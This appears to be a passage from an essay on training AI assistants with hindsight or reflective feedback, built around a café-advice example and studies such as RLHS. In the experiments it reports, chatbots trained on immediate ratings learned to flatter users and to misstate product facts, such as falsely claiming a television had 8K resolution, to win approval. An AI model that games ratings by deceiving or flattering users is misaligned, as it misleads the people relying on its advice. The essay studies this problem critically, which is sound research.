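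To make a considered decision to defer to someone, a person also needs some idea of who they are deferring to. Someone who hires a financial adviser would want to know if the adviser agreed with every client. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues thought the flattering AI was giving them an objective opinion, so they can't have knowingly chosen flattery. But when a person says "I just want cheering up tonight, I'll do the sums tomorrow", their approval of a cheerful answer is informed, and there is little reason to override it.

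Developers can therefore decide how much respect an approval deserves by asking whether the user would still approve after learning the relevant facts. Ratings collected once outcomes are known can help answer that question. If the café user sees the rent figures and still wants to go ahead, because a few years of running a café matter more to them than their savings, the disagreement is about values and the user's view should prevail. An assistant that kept repeating its warning would be imposing someone else's attitude to risk. Developers should also allow for their own factual mistakes, since the user may own the building and pay no rent.

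Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, putting those people's immediate safety ahead of their empowerment. This is paternalism in the usual sense, and few people would object to it when someone is at risk of suicide. An ordinary business decision doesn't call for it, so the assistant can tell the café user what the plan leaves out and then help with whatever they decide.

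## Judgments made on reflection or after the outcome is known

The café user could come to reject response A in several ways. They might think the same plan over for a week, get a quote for the rent, or open the café and watch the bank balance. Any of these could produce a better judgment than an immediate thumbs-up, but each corrects different mistakes.

| What changes | What the café user might realise | What they could still get wrong |
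|---|---|---|
| They think for longer | A steady income matters more to them than they had assumed | They still haven't noticed the missing rent |
| They learn more facts | The money would run out in month five | They may misjudge what running a café is like |
| They see the outcome | The money did run out | They may blame the advice for bad luck |

Thinking for longer doesn't guarantee learning anything. Someone who spends a week thinking about opening a café while relying on a mistaken budget may only grow fonder of the idea. Even a user who has seen the outcome of one choice doesn't know where the other would have led.

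### Foresight value and hindsight value

A person who rates advice right after a conversation has to predict how well it will work, and the AI's answer influences that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings therefore rewards an AI for making people optimistic, whether or not the advice helps them.

To make this precise, they define a person's utility as the sum of how well things go at each step after the conversation:

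$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The conversation ends at step $k$, and we look $N$ steps ahead. At each step, $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the person does, and $r$ is how good the result is for them. The number $\gamma$ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

Now write $z$ for the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, and $EU(s, z)$ for the utility they can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on that state of mind. Foresight value averages over what the person believes about the world. Hindsight value averages over the predictions of a world model, a system that simulates what happens next:

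$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{person's beliefs given } z}\,[EU(s, z)]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{world model}}\,[EU(s, z)]$$

In both, the AI's answer affects what the person does next, because it changes the state of mind they act on. The answer also affects how well they expect things to go, but only in foresight value.

Suppose response A leaves the café user 90% sure that the café will succeed, when the real chance is 20%. Success is worth 10 to them and failure is worth −10. The foresight value of response A is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8, and its hindsight value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10, or −6. Response B persuades the user to keep their job, which is worth 0. A person judging by foresight picks A, while one judging by hindsight picks B. Making A more persuasive would raise its foresight value towards 10 but leave its hindsight value at −6.

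### Simulating what happens next

Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome, because waiting five months for every rating would be slow and it would be wrong to let people lose their savings to produce training data. In their main test, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop and can see the prices and features of three products. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the features only by asking.

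The researchers collected feedback in five steps:

1. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, plays a customer who talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The simulated customer reasons about what it has heard and decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, again Llama-3.1-70B, simulates the result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. With this information, the simulated customer chooses the shop that served it better.
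5. The researchers use about 10,000 of these choices to train the chatbot, either by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimization.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made without step 3. They call this method RLHF and the method with simulated outcomes RLHS, although a language model rather than people supplied the feedback in both.

They measured benefit with a simple rule:

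$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{cheapest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it meets the requirement} \end{cases}$$

In one example, televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 have 8K resolution, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, doesn't include its resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77, and buying the cheapest set scores −1 if it turns out not to be 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest set had 8K resolution, and the simulated customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

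The same thing happened across many scenarios. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model, by reinforcement learning with immediate feedback. Simulated customers' average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When the training used hindsight feedback instead, the average rating was only 0.41, but average utility was 0.18. Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses gave similar results.

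This experiment avoids one weakness of the disputed reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The shop's chatbot was given the correct information and still learned to misstate it. But the researchers designed the customer to be unable to check anything before giving feedback, so the result applies best to advice that users have to take on trust.

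Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims don't influence the world model's mistakes. When they used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the world model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But training can still reward advice that leads people towards whatever the world model overrates. If the world model always left out rent, response A would be rated well in hindsight too. Simulating the café would also mean forecasting months of trade, whereas simulating a shop purchase mostly involves checking a list of features.

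### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

The researchers then tested two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, but everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

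| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 difference between the immediate ratings could easily have arisen by chance. A developer who compared these chatbots on immediate customer satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

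Immediate ratings were also more informative about the better chatbot. People who liked the RLHS chatbot more tended to have bought better products, but the researchers found no such reliable link for the RLHF chatbot. This is a problem for developers who want to use approval to find out whether an assistant is honest, because approval may be informative mainly when the assistant is already honest.

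The last three rows of the table all depend heavily on whether the product met the requirement, which the buyers had just learned, so they are not three separate confirmations. The buyers were not spending their own money, and the researchers had assigned the requirements. The 200 participants also saw only a small number of different answers, because the chatbots had generated them in advance for just ten shopping scenarios.

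The shopping task also has a right answer, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Hindsight would show that the café user's money ran out, but not whether running a café for five months had been worth it.

It is less certain that human raters would have produced the same training data as Llama-3.1-70B. To check, the researchers had 30 people compare the shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a model that matched the majority 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

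### Harms that hindsight doesn't reveal

Liang and colleagues report a failure that hindsight training did not prevent. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the RLHS chatbot described the $950 one as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied once they saw that the racks adjusted. The researchers' rule gave the purchase a fairly good score of 0.81. But the customer had overpaid by $180 and couldn't find out, because they saw the outcome only for the product they bought, which the researchers call partial hindsight. The researchers also tested full hindsight, in which the simulated customer receives all the relevant information, but real users rarely get that.

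People who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom a chatbot had wrongly put off a suitable product had no way to discover the mistake and regret it. The same lack of feedback could bias hindsight ratings toward caution outside the shop. If the café user owns the building and response B's mistaken warning about rent persuades them to keep their job, they may remain grateful to the assistant for years, whereas a user who follows response A and goes bankrupt will certainly know that the plan failed. A developer who trained on later ratings would therefore hear about bad encouragement far more often than bad discouragement.

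Some users never discover that advice was false, as with the Claude users who acted on false beliefs and expressed no regret. Suppose, for example, that half of an assistant's answers are helpful and half are harmful. Users approve of 90% of the helpful answers, 10% of the harmful answers they have discovered to be harmful, and 90% of the other harmful answers. If they discover every harm before rating, an approved answer has a 90% chance of being helpful. The chance falls to 64% if they discover half of the harms, and to 55% if they discover a fifth.

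### When to ask

How much harm people report depends partly on when the developer asks them. The café owner might give the advice five stars in month one, then one star in month five, when they have no money left. Two years later, they might have a better job because of what they learned and be glad they tried.

Liang and colleagues prove that judgments approach the ideal as people see further ahead. In their model, everything after step $N$ can contribute at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible total, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If each step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.95, up to 74% of what could matter to the user still lies ahead after month five, and up to 15% after three years. The guarantee depends on discounting the future, so a developer would have to decide how much a user's later life counts.

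Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose that cafés survive 60% of the time when their owners receive good advice and 40% of the time when they receive bad advice. A developer compares one owner from each group, prefers the advice given to the owner whose café survived, and tosses a coin if both cafés survived or both failed. The developer will prefer the good advice only 60% of the time. With 200 owners in each group, the 20-point gap in survival would stand out clearly from chance. Outcomes can therefore be good evidence about a type of advice or a version of an assistant, but weak evidence about a single response.

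Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, nevertheless want developers to collect such evidence. They propose that every provider offer an optional mode for personal decisions and long-term goals. Developers would judge this mode by delayed measures, such as whether users regret a decision, feel clearer about it or have made progress towards their goals. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later. At first, developers would use the answers only for evaluation, and would train on a measure only after validating it. Anderson and colleagues still consider immediate preferences a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

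A rating given weeks later is difficult to trace to one response among hundreds. Anderson and colleagues' example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a sensible reply on any one evening, but after weeks of such replies the user has put off an honest look at the situation. They suggest three kinds of training signal, at increasing cost:

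- **Signs within a single reply:** researchers score features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view.
- **Predicted outcomes:** a model learns from part of a conversation to predict how things eventually turn out, and its predictions guide training.
- **Whole histories:** developers compare series of conversations that ended in regret with series that ended well.

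Scoring single replies is cheapest but leaves the original problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the features being scored lead to better lives. A model that predicts people's eventual satisfaction has a similar weakness, because it may reward whatever keeps them from discovering a mistake.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are hard to do well and could intrude on privacy, and they recommend collecting as little data as possible. Nearly all the paid participants in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues responded to follow-up. Ordinary users would probably respond less often, and the café owner who has just lost everything may be among the least willing. Anderson and colleagues argue for the new mode in a position paper but don't test it.

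### Drawing out a person's values in conversation

People can reflect before anyone acts on the advice, so reflection is more practical than waiting for outcomes. It also suits questions about what matters to someone, which we can't settle by measuring an outcome such as their bank balance. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people work out their own standards and then applies them to new cases.

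In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They had to define what it meant for the character to behave respectfully. Each person first saw a few contrasting examples and said whether the behavior in each was respectful and why. The language model GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might have overlooked. The person explained which of these mattered. Anyone whose view had changed could revise their answers.

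The system then looked for the new example it was least sure about. If $p$ is the probability that it assigns to "respectful", its uncertainty is

$$1 - |p - (1 - p)|$$

This is 1 when the system is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. The person judged that example and explained the verdict. Finally, GPT-3.5 used the whole conversation to predict how this person would classify further examples.

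To test it, Blair and colleagues compared its predictions with each participant's own labels. They also tested a version that collected examples and explanations without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Study | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Moral dilemmas for self-driving cars (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

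The improvement is fairly well established in the first study, with a margin of error from 5 to 13 points, and much less certain in the second. Reflection was not always the best method. On the dilemmas, a small network trained on 30 of a person's own labels did better, predicting the rest with 79% accuracy. On respectful behaviour, where people's definitions varied more, the network was only 59% accurate and the conversation worked better. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second, compared with a minute and a half for the café rater.

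A more accurate prediction could mean that reflection helped people express values they already had, or that it gave them new ones. In interviews, some participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They labelled the test examples after the conversation, so a suggestion could influence their labels and also appear in the text that GPT-3.5 used to predict those labels. The researchers did not check whether participants held the same views a month later. They also did not test whether participants benefited, since the way the character picked apples had no effect on participants' lives.

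An AI that asks the questions can therefore steer the answers, even by accident. It could ask the café user, "Would you regret never having tried?" or "How would you feel about losing your pension?" Both are fair questions, but the user's conclusion may depend on which one they think hard about. A developer could check for steering by giving similar users the same considerations in different orders, or from systems with different starting assumptions. If the users' conclusions depended on the order or the system, the developer would have little reason to treat those conclusions as what users really want.

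### The fully informed self

Philosophers have tried to remove these accidental effects of order and emphasis by imagining a person who has considered everything. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton holds that what is good for a person is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their actual situation and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this a full-information account. It makes a stronger claim than the evidential view, which treats such a preference only as evidence of what benefits the person.

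In *Moral Realism*, another 1986 paper, Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. If he had full information, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

The informed self acts as an adviser to the actual, uninformed self. A café user who knew everything would not need a lesson about rent, but would want their uninformed self to get one. If we asked only what the informed user wanted to read, we would wrongly conclude that response B was useless.

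In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) doubts that anyone could have the knowledge this account requires. To compare two lives, the adviser needs to know what each is like to live, which a description may not convey. But an adviser who has lived many kinds of life can no longer know what life is like for someone who has known only one kind, perhaps because they were raised in a closed religious community. Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He doubts that this would produce a single trustworthy ranking. He also worries that an adviser who had known far richer lives might see the person's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think it not worth living.

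In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions the adviser's authority. What people notice and care about depends on their character, and absorbing so much information could change that character. A timid person who vividly remembered a hundred bold lives would probably no longer be timid. The actual person could then reasonably ask why they should take this stranger's wishes as a guide to their own good.

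These objections are much weaker against small corrections. Telling the café user about the rent doesn't turn them into someone else, and they don't need to have lived every possible life to use the information. A developer can therefore ask what a user would choose after learning a few important facts, without solving the problem of full information. The developer still has to decide which facts are important, and can't base that decision on the user's existing preferences, because the user doesn't yet know what they are missing.

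### Recording why someone wants something

Because of the same difficulty, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need more than corrected preferences. Economists and philosophers have proposed ignoring choices people make under the influence of addiction, bias or ignorance. The paper replies that someone must first decide what counts as a distortion or as full information, and that a ranking of options can't settle this. Such corrections can also only remove bad preferences, and don't explain what the remaining ones are for.

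A ranking doesn't show the reason behind it. Two people may both put career before relationships, one from ambition and the other because of family pressure. Two users who want to open a café may both prefer response A, though one wants independence and the other wants to impress a brother. The first might be just as happy running a market stall, which avoids the rent. An assistant given only their rankings would have no basis for suggesting the stall to the first user but not the second.

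Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what a person cares about, why, and how one concern supports another. These should help to separate lasting values from passing impulses and to apply a value where nobody has yet stated a preference. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health is hoping for vitality and joy, and stop suggesting ways to live as long as possible. Blair and colleagues' system does something related on a small scale by keeping people's explanations as well as their verdicts.

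The approach requires a judgment about what counts as a value, such as whether someone's love of gambling is a value or an addiction. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without dictating what they say, but grammar is rarely as controversial as these judgments. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their argument is a good reason for developers to record why people prefer a response, but there is not yet proof that models built from those reasons would benefit users more.

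### What developers say they are aiming for

Anthropic has made reflective endorsement part of its stated aims. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that Claude should be helpful rather than merely pleasing, avoid flattery, and give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They accept only forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said that they want to improve.

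Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, usually without asking them to reflect, so it faces much the same problem as a rater judging for a stranger. Askell and colleagues suggest that it can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on what people have long recognised as caring or harmful. They count flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful. This approach resembles Hausman's use of platitudes and has the same limits. Nearly everyone agrees that an adviser shouldn't flatter the café user, but common wisdom doesn't settle how much income a person should give up for independence.

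OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's own decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, as its formal framework for how its models behave. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The February 2025 version also allows an assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. Under either company's principles, an assistant should tell the café user about the rent and then leave the choice to them.

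These documents are evidence of what the companies intend. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so it may well influence Claude's behaviour, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't show whether the published version succeeds, because the conversations predate its release in January 2026.

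Success would also be easy to mismeasure. Askell and colleagues want people to leave their conversations with Claude "feeling better off", and a user who has just read response A feels that way. They also hope people will feel that Claude has had a positive effect on their lives, and Anthropic could check this by asking the café user again after month five.
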